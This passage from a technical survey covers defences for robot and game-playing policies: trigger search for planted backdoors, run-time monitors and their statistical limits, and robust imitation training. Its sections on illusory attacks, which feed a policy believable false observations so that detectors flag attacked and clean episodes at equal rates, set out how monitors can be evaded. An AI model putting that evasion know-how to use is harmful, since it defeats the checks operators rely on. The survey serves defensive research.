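The 99.7% for the humanoid is the share of searches that succeeded, which is weak evidence of how many kinds of backdoor the method would find. A defender can repeat a failed search. If each run succeeds 73.5% of the time, three independent runs would all miss the trigger only about 2% of the time, though some policies are probably harder to search than others. Random search did nearly as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant task, so that task is a poor test of whether a better search strategy helps.

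Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can protect the policy while it runs. It checks whether the opponent's latest action falls in a region around a known trigger action. If so, it simulates the policy's chosen action and slightly altered versions of it a few steps ahead, then takes the one with the highest simulated return. Otherwise the policy acts as usual, so its performance doesn't change when no trigger is detected.

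With the trigger present, Plan2Cleanse's replanning raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, while PolicyCleanse reached 39.7%. A clean agent won 47.0% under the same conditions. This suggests that part of the gain comes from planning ahead, which might help any policy. Running the planner on the clean agent would show how much of the gain comes from removing the backdoor. On the ant task, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, below the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining.

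The search is simpler for patch triggers in Atari. Plan2Cleanse divides the screen into 49 cells and fills in one at a time from its surroundings. If filling in exactly one of the cells changes the policy's action, that cell gets a vote. Replanning based on these votes raised the average Pong score under attack from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 is a win every time. The score reached only 0.75 against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

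### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

Searching for low return can turn up failures that nobody planted. Most policies handle some situations badly, and an opponent trained to find them may succeed even against a clean policy. Either discovery is useful to the owner, but a backdoor is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else it provided, while an ordinary weakness may only call for more training.

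Chen and colleagues' best evidence on this point comes from their control runs. They ran the full search on clean models in every environment and found no valid triggers. They also ran the backdoored policies without a trigger and saw no failures that met their criteria, which rules out the possibility that the policies fall over on their own.

They then measured how far the triggers they found were from the planted ones. In the humanoid task, the average distance was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for sequences from a clean agent. For the ant, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. The found triggers therefore resemble the planted ones somewhat more than normal play does. A better test would compare the found triggers with other sequences that also make an agent fail, since those might differ from normal play in a similar direction.

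The control probably depends on how robust the clean policy is. These agents play well enough that a short search doesn't find a way to make them fail. VLA models are more fragile, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* and the unpoisoned SmolVLA's trouble with an unfamiliar word showed. A search for events that lower a VLA model's success would find many even without a backdoor, and replay would confirm them, because ordinary weaknesses can be as repeatable as backdoors.

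One remedy would be to test each discovered sequence on a second policy trained on trusted data for the same task. A sequence that makes both policies fail probably exposes an ordinary weakness, while one that makes only the suspect policy fail deserves investigation. This test wouldn't be conclusive, since two clean policies can also have different weaknesses. BIRD uses a more specific clue, the gap between estimated and real reward, but this is available only for policies that come with a value function.

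### What a VLA model would require

The first obstacle for PolicyGuard is the amount of data. Guo and Huang used 20,000 clean episodes, while LIBERO has 6,500 demonstrations across all 130 tasks. A real arm taking 30 seconds per attempt would need about a week of continuous operation to record 20,000 episodes, not counting time to reset the objects. The encoder would also have to handle colour images from several cameras and a written instruction, instead of the small greyscale frames and body positions used in the tests. Guo and Huang acknowledge that nobody has checked whether the variance stays informative with noisy sensors and changing conditions.

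Action chunks would leave a monitor less time to respond. In the tests, a backdoored agent needed seven to ten bad steps to fail, which left time to raise an alarm after the first few. A VLA model may commit the robot to a chunk of 25 or 50 steps at once, so the monitor would have to check the planned actions before the robot moves, or stop the robot partway through the chunk.

Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, reproduce the trigger and report the outcome. Meeting these requirements seems feasible when checking a model before deployment. If an episode requires 50 predictions and OpenVLA takes 321 milliseconds for each, 1,000 episodes take about four and a half hours, plus simulation time.

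Replanning while the robot works would be slow with OpenVLA. In the humanoid task, each replaced action required 500 simulated attempts of four steps, or 2,000 steps in all, which would take almost 11 minutes at one OpenVLA prediction per step. Running the simulations in parallel and executing several actions per prediction would help, but the gap between 11 minutes and real-time control is very large. The mobile-network version needed only 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds, because its controller is much simpler. The planner also has to assume what the opponent will do next, which is harder when a person in a kitchen takes the opponent's place.

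The defender would also have to decide which events to search over. In the games, the opponent's possible actions are known in advance, but a VLA model's trigger might be a word, an object, a gesture, a change of lighting or a particular sequence of these. A search over objects alone would miss a trigger that is a gesture.

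## What a trajectory can reveal about an attack

A run-time monitor uses a sequence of observations and actions to decide whether someone is interfering. The monitors described so far score different things, such as unfamiliarity or prediction error, but each must determine whether its sequence came from the probability distribution of clean episodes or that of attacked ones. The difference between these distributions limits how well any monitor can detect an attack.

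### Measuring the difference

Call the distribution of clean trajectories $P_0$ and the distribution of attacked ones $P_1$. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of trajectories. A detector flags some set of trajectories, so

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked episodes is 0.3, a detector that flags 5% of clean episodes can catch at most 35% of attacked ones. A larger network won't raise that limit, though an extra sensor might.

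TV is hard to compute for long trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is more convenient because it adds up over steps:

$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{P_1}\Big[ D\big(P_1(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the detector receives at step *t*, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The earlier example had a 1 mm bias in steps that scatter by 2 mm. If the steps are independent, each contributes 1²/(2 × 2²) = 0.125 to the divergence, and 50 steps contribute 6.25.

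Conditioning on earlier steps matters because a sequence can be impossible even when every frame in it is genuine, as it would be if someone shuffled the frames of a clean episode. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a less extreme case from power-grid control. A carefully limited attack produced observations that a maximum mean discrepancy test could not distinguish from the originals, but the same test on the differences between successive observations left open the possibility of detection. That test used many observations at once, though, and a live monitor has to decide after a few.

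### How quickly evidence accumulates

CUSUM, the running total that Hu and colleagues applied to prediction errors, has a standard form when both distributions are known:

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)$$

In the example, a step 3 mm to the biased side adds 0.625 to the total, and a step with no deviation subtracts 0.125. The total tends to fall during clean operation and rise during an attack. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long clean stretch from pushing the total so low that it hides a later attack.

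Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, used this theory to study attackers who change a policy's actions on their way to the motors. If the defender wants an average of $\bar{T}$ steps between false alarms, and *I* is the average divergence per step under attack, then for large $\bar{T}$ the worst-case expected delay of any test is at least about

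$$\frac{\ln \bar{T}}{I}$$

CUSUM approaches this limit. The table applies it to a bias of 1 mm per step, with 50 steps per second and one false alarm per hour (every 180,000 steps).

| Normal scatter of a step | Divergence per step | Delay | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2 | 6 steps | 0.6 cm |
| 2 mm | 0.125 | 97 steps | 9.7 cm |
| 5 mm | 0.02 | 605 steps | 60 cm |

Cutting false alarms to one a day adds only 25 steps to the delay in the middle row, because the delay grows with the logarithm of $\bar{T}$. The noise affects the delay far more. The attacker's change is the same size in every row, which illustrates Russo and Proutiere's main argument that limiting the size of a perturbation does not make it stealthy. A small change to a very regular motion is easy to detect, although researchers often call an attack imperceptible because each change is small.

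Detection on a real robot will usually take longer than these delays, because the defender rarely knows $P_1$. A practical choice is to design the test for the smallest bias worth catching, although it will then detect other attacks more slowly than the ideal test would.

Russo and Proutiere's monitor sees the true state of the world, so a harmful attack leaves evidence it can observe. If *I* is zero, the states follow their usual distribution, so a return computed from those states and the policy's chosen actions doesn't change. They also prove that the loss in return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions with and without the attack. Because the bound doesn't depend on the policy, they take it as a hint that some systems may have no robust policy, in which case effort would be better spent on detection. The bound is too loose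 to support this strongly. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is informative only when the distance is below about 0.5%.

### Attacks that leave no evidence

An attacker who controls the observations can do harm without leaving evidence in them. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who show the policy a believable episode that isn't the one taking place. If everything the detector receives has exactly the same distribution as in clean episodes, the total variation distance (TV) is zero and the detection rate equals the false positive rate. For example, a detector that flags 3% of clean episodes also flags 3% of attacked ones. Longer episodes don't help, because the divergence is zero at every step.

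Franzmeyer and colleagues compare this to feeding recorded footage to a security camera. With a robot, the attacker has a harder job, because the false observations must respond to each action as the real world would. The result therefore depends on several conditions:

- The attacker controls every observation the detector uses, and the detector has no independent measure of reward.
- The attacker can predict how the unattacked environment would respond to the policy's actions.
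- The false episodes start in the usual variety of ways, yet the policy's responses to them do harm in the real situation.

Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that these conditions cannot be satisfied in some environments. Satisfying them against a camera-driven arm would require generating convincing video that reacts to the arm's every movement. A printed patch does far less, so the limit does not explain why a monitor misses one.

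The experiments used four simulated control tasks with low-dimensional states instead of camera images: balancing a pole on a cart, holding a pendulum upright, and moving each of two simulated bodies forward. The researchers trained a small network for each task to predict the next observation. Their detector flagged an episode if any observation differed from the network's prediction by more than a threshold, which they set to flag about 3% of clean episodes.

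They tested a perfect illusory attack, which meets the conditions exactly, and a learned one, which gives up some consistency to do more damage. They compared both with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that limits the size of each change but ignores consistency over time. Each cell gives the share of episodes flagged, then the average return.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
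|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

The last column matches the theory closely. It also shows that an undetectable attack can be fairly mild, since Hopper kept 71% of its return. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Hopper's foot moves in much the same way whatever the policy observes.

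The results for the learned attack are weaker evidence of a limit on detection. The attack leaves statistical traces in principle, but this detector was not built to accumulate them. Because the simulations are deterministic, a single impossible transition is conclusive, so the CUSUM rule reduces to checking each transition separately. A detector that added up small discrepancies might do better. Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes, so about 30 flags would be normal. HalfCheetah had none, which suggests that the false observations followed the predictions more closely than real ones do. A test for observations that fit too well might catch this attack, at least over many episodes.

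People did no better against the learned attack. Ten graduate students watched an introductory video of CartPole and one of Pendulum, both without attacks, then judged whether further clips showed the same system. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP clips as suspicious, compared with 32% of the learned illusory clips and 34% of the clean ones. In CartPole under SA-MDP, the cart visibly jumped sideways. With roughly a hundred judgements per condition, the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between the illusory and clean clips. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long, which gave viewers little chance to notice gradual changes.

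### An observation the attacker cannot alter

Hardening the policy didn't stop the learned attack in these experiments. On a normalised scale, the attack did 67% damage on average without a defence, 59% when the researchers added random noise to the observations, and 65% when the policy had trained against an adversary.

Franzmeyer and colleagues propose what they call reality feedback, an observation channel that the attacker cannot change. Let *y* be the observations under the attacker's control and *z* the protected ones. Then

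$$D\big(P_1(y,z) \,\|\, P_0(y,z)\big) \;\ge\; D\big(P_1(z) \,\|\, P_0(z)\big)$$

The attacker can choose *y* freely, but *z* still depends on what really happens. If the harm changes the distribution of *z*, the right-hand side is above zero and no choice of *y* can remove the evidence. Even if *z* looks normal on its own, it may be inconsistent with *y*.

In CartPole, the researchers protected either the cart's readings or the pole's, and trained the policy against an attacker who could alter the rest. The policy learned to use the protected readings. The pole's readings were more valuable than the cart's, which makes sense because the task is to keep the pole up.

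A robot arm's joint readings can reveal that an image misrepresents the arm, but not that it misrepresents the target object. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their defence. If the altered image shows a cup 5 cm to the left, the arm reaches 5 cm to the left, and the joint readings agree with the image. To detect this attack, the defender needs a protected channel that carries information about the cup, for instance from a second camera that the attacker can't also alter or a gripper sensor that registers when the fingers close on nothing.

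### Twenty false alarms in one episode

Most attacks leave some evidence, and a monitor can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. PolicyGuard provides a worked example. On Pong, Guo and Huang measured a false positive rate of 0.101 per step and a recall (the share of triggered steps caught) of 0.753. A clean 200-step episode therefore produces an average of

$$200 \times 0.101 \approx 20 \text{ false alarms}$$

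One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flags in a row. A 200-step episode contains 198 windows of three consecutive steps. If steps are independent, the expected number of false alarms is 198 × 0.101³, or about 0.2, a hundredfold reduction. But the chance of catching an attack in a given window falls to 0.753³, or about 0.43.

An attack usually lasts longer than three steps, so the rule has more than one chance to raise an alarm. Under the same assumption, it raises one within four triggered steps 53% of the time and within seven 80% of the time. Seven is about the fewest triggered steps needed to make an Atari agent fail. The recall figure covers only the first four, so applying it to the next three is a guess. About 17% of clean episodes would still contain a false alarm.

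Real steps are not independent. Successive Pong inputs share most of their frames, and PolicyGuard's encoding also carries information forward, so one false flag makes the next more likely. Suppose a false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The average is still 20 flagged steps per episode, but now

$$198 \times 0.101 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 13$$

windows contain three in a row, instead of 0.2. They would form two or three separate bursts, so an operator might experience them as two or three alarms. Recall on a three-step window would also rise if flags cluster during attacks. In the extreme case where all three steps always agree, the rule changes neither the false positive rate nor the recall, and only delays the alarm.

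Flags can also be concentrated in certain episodes, for example because those episodes contain unusual but harmless situations. If 10.1% of clean episodes were flagged at every step and the rest were never flagged, the false positive rate per step would still be 0.101. The published rate is therefore consistent with anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100% of clean episodes containing a false alarm. Narrowing that range requires counting how many clean episodes contain one.

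### When attacks are rare

Guo and Huang evaluated PolicyGuard on 10,000 steps sampled evenly from benign and backdoored policies. With equal numbers of clean and triggered steps, 88% of flags would be correct:

$$\frac{0.753}{0.753 + 0.101} \approx 0.88$$

Just 0.7% of the same detector's flags are correct if an attacker triggers one step in 1,000. Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC don't show this drop because they don't depend on how common attacks are.

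Counting by episode improves the figures but does not remove the problem. The table compares two detectors. The three-flag rule on Pong has an estimated detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 17%, assuming that steps are independent. Franzmeyer and colleagues' CartPole detector, tested against SA-MDP, caught every attack and flagged about 3% of clean episodes.

| Episodes under attack | Alarms that are real, Pong | Alarms that are real, CartPole |
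|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

Even a detector that never misses an attack can produce mostly false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot slow down and take another image, but if each alarm stops a production line, operators will probably switch the detector off.

A defender should therefore set the threshold by episode, as STAC's calibration does. If the detector scores single steps, the defender should calibrate on the highest score in each clean episode. The recorded episodes already contain the dependence between steps, so the defender doesn't have to model it. For a robot that works continuously, the average time between false alarms is a better target, because the longer an episode runs, the more likely a score is to cross any fixed threshold.

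Limiting false alarms over a whole episode can require a far stricter threshold than published step-level results use. If false alarms were independent across steps, keeping them to 3% of 200-step episodes would require a per-step false positive rate of about 0.00015, roughly 660 times lower than PolicyGuard's on Pong. The detector would then catch fewer attacks.

Very low false-alarm rates also take a long time to verify. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack and the monitor catches 80% of those, at least half its alarms will be real only if it flags no more than 0.08% of clean episodes. To show this with 95% confidence, the defender would need about 3,750 clean episodes with no false alarms. At 30 seconds each, that is 31 hours of robot time, and the defender would have to repeat the test for a new camera or task.

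## Imitation objectives that tolerate corrupted demonstrations

A robust training objective leaves bad demonstrations in the dataset and limits how far they can change the policy. Unlike screening and run-time monitoring, this doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The defender doesn't have to identify the bad demonstrations, but usually has to assume that most of the data is good.

### Why a few bad actions matter

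The behaviour cloning loss is an average over state-action pairs, so a few extreme values can change it greatly. Suppose a policy predicts a motor command between −1 and 1 as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Leaving out a constant, a correct action has a loss of about 0.5, while an action one unit from the prediction has a loss of 1/(2 × 0.05²) = 200. If 2% of the actions are that far off, they contribute about eight times as much to the average as the rest combined, and training shifts the policy to accommodate them.

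Published measurements of how much corrupted data harms behaviour cloning seem to conflict. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, corrupted up to 20% of the actions in simulated control tasks, and the return of behaviour cloning fell drastically. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted 30% of the data, and the performance of behaviour cloning fell by an average of only 0.4% with random noise and 13.4% with adversarial noise. The six other methods they tested all lost more.

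But half of Yang and colleagues' tests altered the rewards or the next states, which behaviour cloning doesn't use, so those tests could not change its score. Where adversarial noise altered the actions, their results imply that behaviour cloning's score fell by 61%, 66% and 21% on the three tasks. Random noise does less harm because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

### Training on the median block

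Liu and colleagues' method, Robust Behavior Cloning, replaces the average with a median of means. They assume an adversary who can replace any fraction ε of the pairs, up to half, with arbitrary values. Training repeats four steps:

1. Shuffle the *N* pairs and divide them into blocks of *b* pairs, where *b* is at most 1/(3ε).
2. In each block, compute the policy's average loss and subtract the average loss of a rival policy.
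3. Find the block where this difference is the median.
4. Using that block alone, adjust the policy to reduce the difference and the rival to increase it.

The limit on *b* ensures that there are at least 3εN blocks. The εN bad pairs can spoil at most εN of them, so at least two thirds contain no bad pair. A spoiled block can then have a very large loss without moving the median much. For example, if five blocks have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 40, the mean is 8.4 but the median is 0.5.

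Written as one objective, the steps aim for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\ \operatorname{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big)$$

where $\ell_j(\pi)$ is the average loss of policy π on block *j*, and π′ is the rival. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big\lVert \hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau\right)$$

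The left side is the squared total variation distance between the learned policy's actions and the expert's, averaged over the states $\rho_E$ that the expert visits. On the right, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ sets the probability that the bound fails, and τ is the value of the objective when training ends. The first term matches the error of behaviour cloning on clean data and shrinks as the dataset grows. Part of τ is proportional to ε, so collecting more data does not remove it.

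The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The defender also needs a good estimate of ε to choose *b*. Training has to reach a small τ, which the method cannot guarantee because the objective is not convex.

A second theorem bounds the lost return by the square root of the same expression, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a τ of 0.02 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is more than 1,400, but the highest possible return is only 100 if rewards are at most 1. The evidence that the design works therefore comes from experiments, though the theory motivates it.

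Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated bodies, with 60,000 state-action pairs for each. They corrupted up to 20% of the actions, replacing each with an extreme or random value. On the corrupted data, the method earned nearly the same return as ordinary behaviour cloning trained on clean data, though the paper shows returns only as graphs. With 15% of the actions corrupted, ordinary behaviour cloning did not reach the expert's level even with more data. The robust version took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary behaviour cloning on clean data to reach 95% of that level.

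### Blocks of pairs or blocks of trajectories?

Liu and colleagues shuffle individual pairs, but a defender could also treat each demonstration as a block. For example, 50 demonstrations of 200 steps contain 10,000 pairs. If 2% of them (200 pairs) are corrupted, the rule allows at most 1/(3 × 0.02) pairs per block, which rounds down to 16 and gives 625 blocks. The probability that a random block of 16 contains no corrupted pair is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%.

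| Location of the 200 bad pairs | Bad blocks, one demonstration each | Bad blocks, 16 random pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| All in one demonstration | 1 of 50 | about 173 of 625 |
| Four in every demonstration | 50 of 50 | about 173 of 625 |

With one block per demonstration, the objective handles the first case easily because 49 blocks are clean. In the second case, every block is bad, including the median one, so the objective offers little more protection than an ordinary average. Random blocks give the same result in both cases, because the assignment doesn't depend on which demonstration each pair came from.

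The better block size depends on what the attacker can change. A malicious contributor supplies whole demonstrations, and blocks of one demonstration each would keep a clean majority even if 24 of the 50 were entirely bad. Someone who can edit the stored dataset can put a few bad steps in every demonstration, and only smaller blocks help against that. Blocks of 200 pairs also break the rule for 2% corruption, so the theorem does not cover them. A theorem that counted bad demonstrations instead of bad pairs might cover them, but Liu and colleagues don't provide one.

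Short windows of consecutive steps are a possible compromise. With ten steps per window, there are 1,000 windows. The first case corrupts 20 of them and the second at most 200, so most stay clean either way. However, steps within a window resemble each other, so a window's average loss is noisier than the average over ten random pairs.

### Weighting whole demonstrations

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration *d* a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to *M*, the number of demonstrations the defender is prepared to trust. For any set of weights, the method finds the most random policy that still matches the weighted demonstrations on a list of chosen features. It then picks the weights that make this policy least random:

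$$\min_{w}\,\max_{\pi}\ -\sum_{d} w_d \sum_{s}\tilde{p}(s,d)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\tilde{p}(s,d)$ is how often state *s* occurs in demonstration *d*, and the rest of the expression is the policy's entropy. Suppose two demonstrations turn left at a junction, a third turns right, and *M* is 2. Equal weights produce a policy that goes left two thirds of the time, with an entropy of 0.64. Putting all the weight on the two that agree reduces the entropy to 0, so the third gets a weight of zero.

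If two demonstrations are malicious and only one is correct, the same calculation discards the correct one. Hussein and colleagues observed this limit on two small control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot. The method ignored adversarial demonstrations until they outnumbered the correct ones. It then did little better than random, as did the methods it was compared with. Random demonstrations were easier to reject, even when in the majority, because they differ from one another.

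An objective that favors low entropy favors consistent demonstrations, and an attacker's demonstrations can be very consistent. The poisoned SmolVLA episodes were perfectly predictable because they used one fixed arm position. The method also handles only discrete actions so far, so it would need to be extended to work on a robot arm.

### Learning from mostly good data

Many datasets mix demonstrations from skilled and clumsy operators without labelling which are which. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) presents RIL-Co, which assumes that more than half the samples come from an expert. RIL-Co builds on adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's own attempts, and the policy earns reward for attempts that the classifier labels as demonstrations. The standard version imitates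 the clumsy operators as well as the skilled ones.

RIL-Co makes two changes. It uses a symmetric loss, for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is constant, and it shows the classifier some demonstrations labelled as non-expert. To obtain those labels, it splits the data in half and trains two classifiers, each of which picks out likely non-expert samples for the other. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that the classifier's error on the mixed data is then

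$$R_{\text{mixed}} = \big(\alpha - \kappa(1-\lambda)\big)\,R_{\text{clean}} + \text{constant}$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is its error at separating expert from non-expert samples, α is the expert share of the data, κ is the share of the policy's own behaviour that is expert, and λ is the weight on the samples labelled non-expert. As long as the factor in brackets is positive, training on mixed data improves the classifier on the task that matters.

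If 60% of the data is expert and the extra labels are not used (λ = 0), the factor starts at 0.6 and falls as the policy improves, reaching −0.4 when the policy fully matches the expert. By then the classifier would be learning to score the clumsy samples above the expert ones. With λ = 0.5, which Tangkaratt and colleagues recommend, the factor for the same data never drops below 0.1.

On four simulated bodies, RIL-Co earned the highest return of the methods tested when about 20% to 40% of the samples came from weaker policies. On clean data, the standard version tended to do better. RIL-Co also needs the policy to practise, and each run in the experiments used 20 million steps of interaction. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need more than four and a half days of continuous operation to complete that many, and a half-trained policy would control it for much of that time.

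*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) reports keeping over 80% of clean performance with up to 60% of the data contaminated. When most of the data is bad, a method can identify which part to imitate only if it has other information, such as a trusted set, or if the corruption is easy to recognise.

### Corrupted rewards, states and dynamics

Offline reinforcement learning depends on more of the recorded data than behaviour cloning does. Yang and colleagues started from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the value *Q* of each recorded action and the value *V* of each state. It then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a larger advantage *Q* − *V*. Corrupted next states harm IQL most because it trains *Q* towards the reward plus the value of the next state, and a false next state can make that target very inaccurate.

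Their robust version, RIQL, puts all state measurements on a common scale and makes two changes to the learning of *Q*:

- It uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. With the changeover at 1, an error of 10 costs 9.5 instead of 50.
- It trains several estimates of *Q* and uses one from the low end of their range. The estimates disagree more on corrupted data, so those actions get a lower value and less weight in the policy.

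The table gives scores averaged over three simulated bodies, with 30% of the data adversarially corrupted. The averages are calculated from Yang and colleagues' results. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Corrupted part | Behaviour cloning | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 22.9 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 11.6 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

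RIQL gained most where IQL had collapsed, but its average score was still 22% below its score on clean data. Yang and colleagues also bound the harm that corruption does to IQL. The bound shrinks with more data only if total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset, so it does not shrink when an attacker always corrupts 30% of the data.

### Do sequence models help?

A Decision Transformer predicts each action from a stretch of recent states, actions and rewards still to come, without estimating *Q*. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested it on small datasets and then built a robust version. This version randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training. It also gives an action with prediction error *e* a weight of $\exp(-\beta e^2)$, so with β = 1, an error of 0.1 keeps 99% of its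 weight and an error of 2 keeps 2%. Finally, it overwrites actions and rewards with its own predictions where the recorded values look like outliers. With adversarial corruption, the average scores were:

| Corrupted part | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 31.2 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Actions | 6.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Rewards | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

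The ordinary Decision Transformer did much better than RIQL with corrupted states or rewards, but only slightly better with corrupted actions. History can show that a state reading is out of place, but the model is trained to reproduce the recorded actions, including false ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of history, because the Decision Transformer also avoids learning *Q*. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL a transformer policy, its overall performance improved significantly, but the same change didn't improve another value-based method. Sequence models therefore seem to help, though not with every algorithm, and the robust training steps matter at least as much when the actions are corrupted.

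Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that deleting corrupted samples did not fully restore performance, particularly with little data, and that sequence models failed on the incomplete trajectories left behind. Their method, *ADG*, repairs the samples instead. One diffusion model detects corrupted steps from the steps around them, and a second, trained on the data that looks clean, corrects the rest. ADG's theory assumes that the corruption resembles random noise, an assumption that a deliberately smooth attack would violate.

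Other recent work makes narrower gains. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that IQL and RIQL still perform significantly worse when states, or several parts of the data at once, are corrupted. It improves both with an optimiser that avoids solutions sensitive to small parameter changes. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies policies that continue learning online from data that may also be corrupted. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests its method with 20% to 40% of actions replaced by random ones. The method did best at every corruption level on a cube-moving task, but on a maze task it led only at 40%.

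### Good on average, wrong under the trigger

Liu and colleagues' guarantee averages over the states that the expert visits. Suppose the learned policy matches the expert everywhere except in states that contain a trigger, where it always does something else. If such states make up a share *p* of the expert's states, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big\lVert \hat{\pi} - \pi_E\big\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot 1 = p$$

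If the trigger never appears in the expert's states, *p* is zero, and the policy satisfies even a perfect bound but fails whenever the trigger is present. A bound on average return can hide the same failure. A policy that always succeeds without the trigger and always fails with it has a 99.9% success rate if the trigger appears in one episode in 1,000, but in deployment the attacker decides how often it appears.

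The median objective might still stop a policy from learning some backdoors. If a backdoored policy and a clean one behave identically on clean data, their losses are equal on every clean block, so the median difference is exactly zero as long as most blocks are clean. Ordinary behaviour cloning would give the backdoored policy a lower loss because it also fits the poisoned pairs. The median objective doesn't reward learning the backdoor, but it doesn't reward unlearning one either, so it wouldn't help a developer remove a backdoor from a pretrained model by fine-tuning.

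Whether the policy learns the backdoor probably depends on how unusual the poisoned actions are. A frozen arm produces large losses early in training, so blocks that contain it would rarely be the median. But a smooth drift that biases steps by 1 mm, when they scatter by 2 mm, adds an average of only 0.125 to the loss of one pair, or 0.008 to a block of 16. Clean blocks already vary by about 0.18, so blocks with a biased pair would be the median almost as often as clean ones, and the policy would train on them. Grouping by demonstration would help with drift, because the average loss of a block made of one biased 200-step demonstration rises by the full 0.125, while normal variation is only about 0.05 if steps are independent.

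The same mechanism can discard useful data. A rare but correct action, such as regrasping a dropped object, also has a high loss early in training, so the loss alone can't distinguish it from poison. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against methods that reweight individual samples, but it also applies to a median of blocks. Splitting the demonstrations among several policies that vote on each action provides a different kind of guarantee, which can cover a particular triggered input.

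### No backdoors, no VLA models

None of the main experiments on Robust Behavior Cloning, Hussein and colleagues' weighting, RIL-Co, RIQL, the robust Decision Transformer and ADG included a backdoor or a VLA model. The policies controlled simulated bodies, simulated manipulators or toy problems, and the corruption lowered performance in general rather than only when a trigger appeared. An easy first test would be to retrain SmolVLA on Bühler and Schutera's poisoned data with a median objective and check whether the arm still freezes.

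Action chunks would complicate that test. With chunks of *k* actions, each bad action appears in up to *k* training samples. If 2% of actions are bad and lie at random positions, the share of 50-action chunks with at least one bad action is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

When bad actions are spread across most chunks, most samples are corrupt, which exceeds the limit of one half in Liu and colleagues' guarantee. If the same bad actions all lie in one demonstration out of 50, only 2% of the chunks are corrupt. Computing the loss separately for each action in a chunk would also reduce the corrupt share to 2% when the bad actions are spread out, but the proof would need to be extended to cover that loss.

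## Certificates that cover a whole episode

A certificate is a proven bound on how far an attack within a stated budget can change a policy's actions or return. The guarantee for median-of-means objectives contains unknown constants, and it averages over the states the expert visits. The certificates below instead give numbers that a defender can compute for a particular policy.

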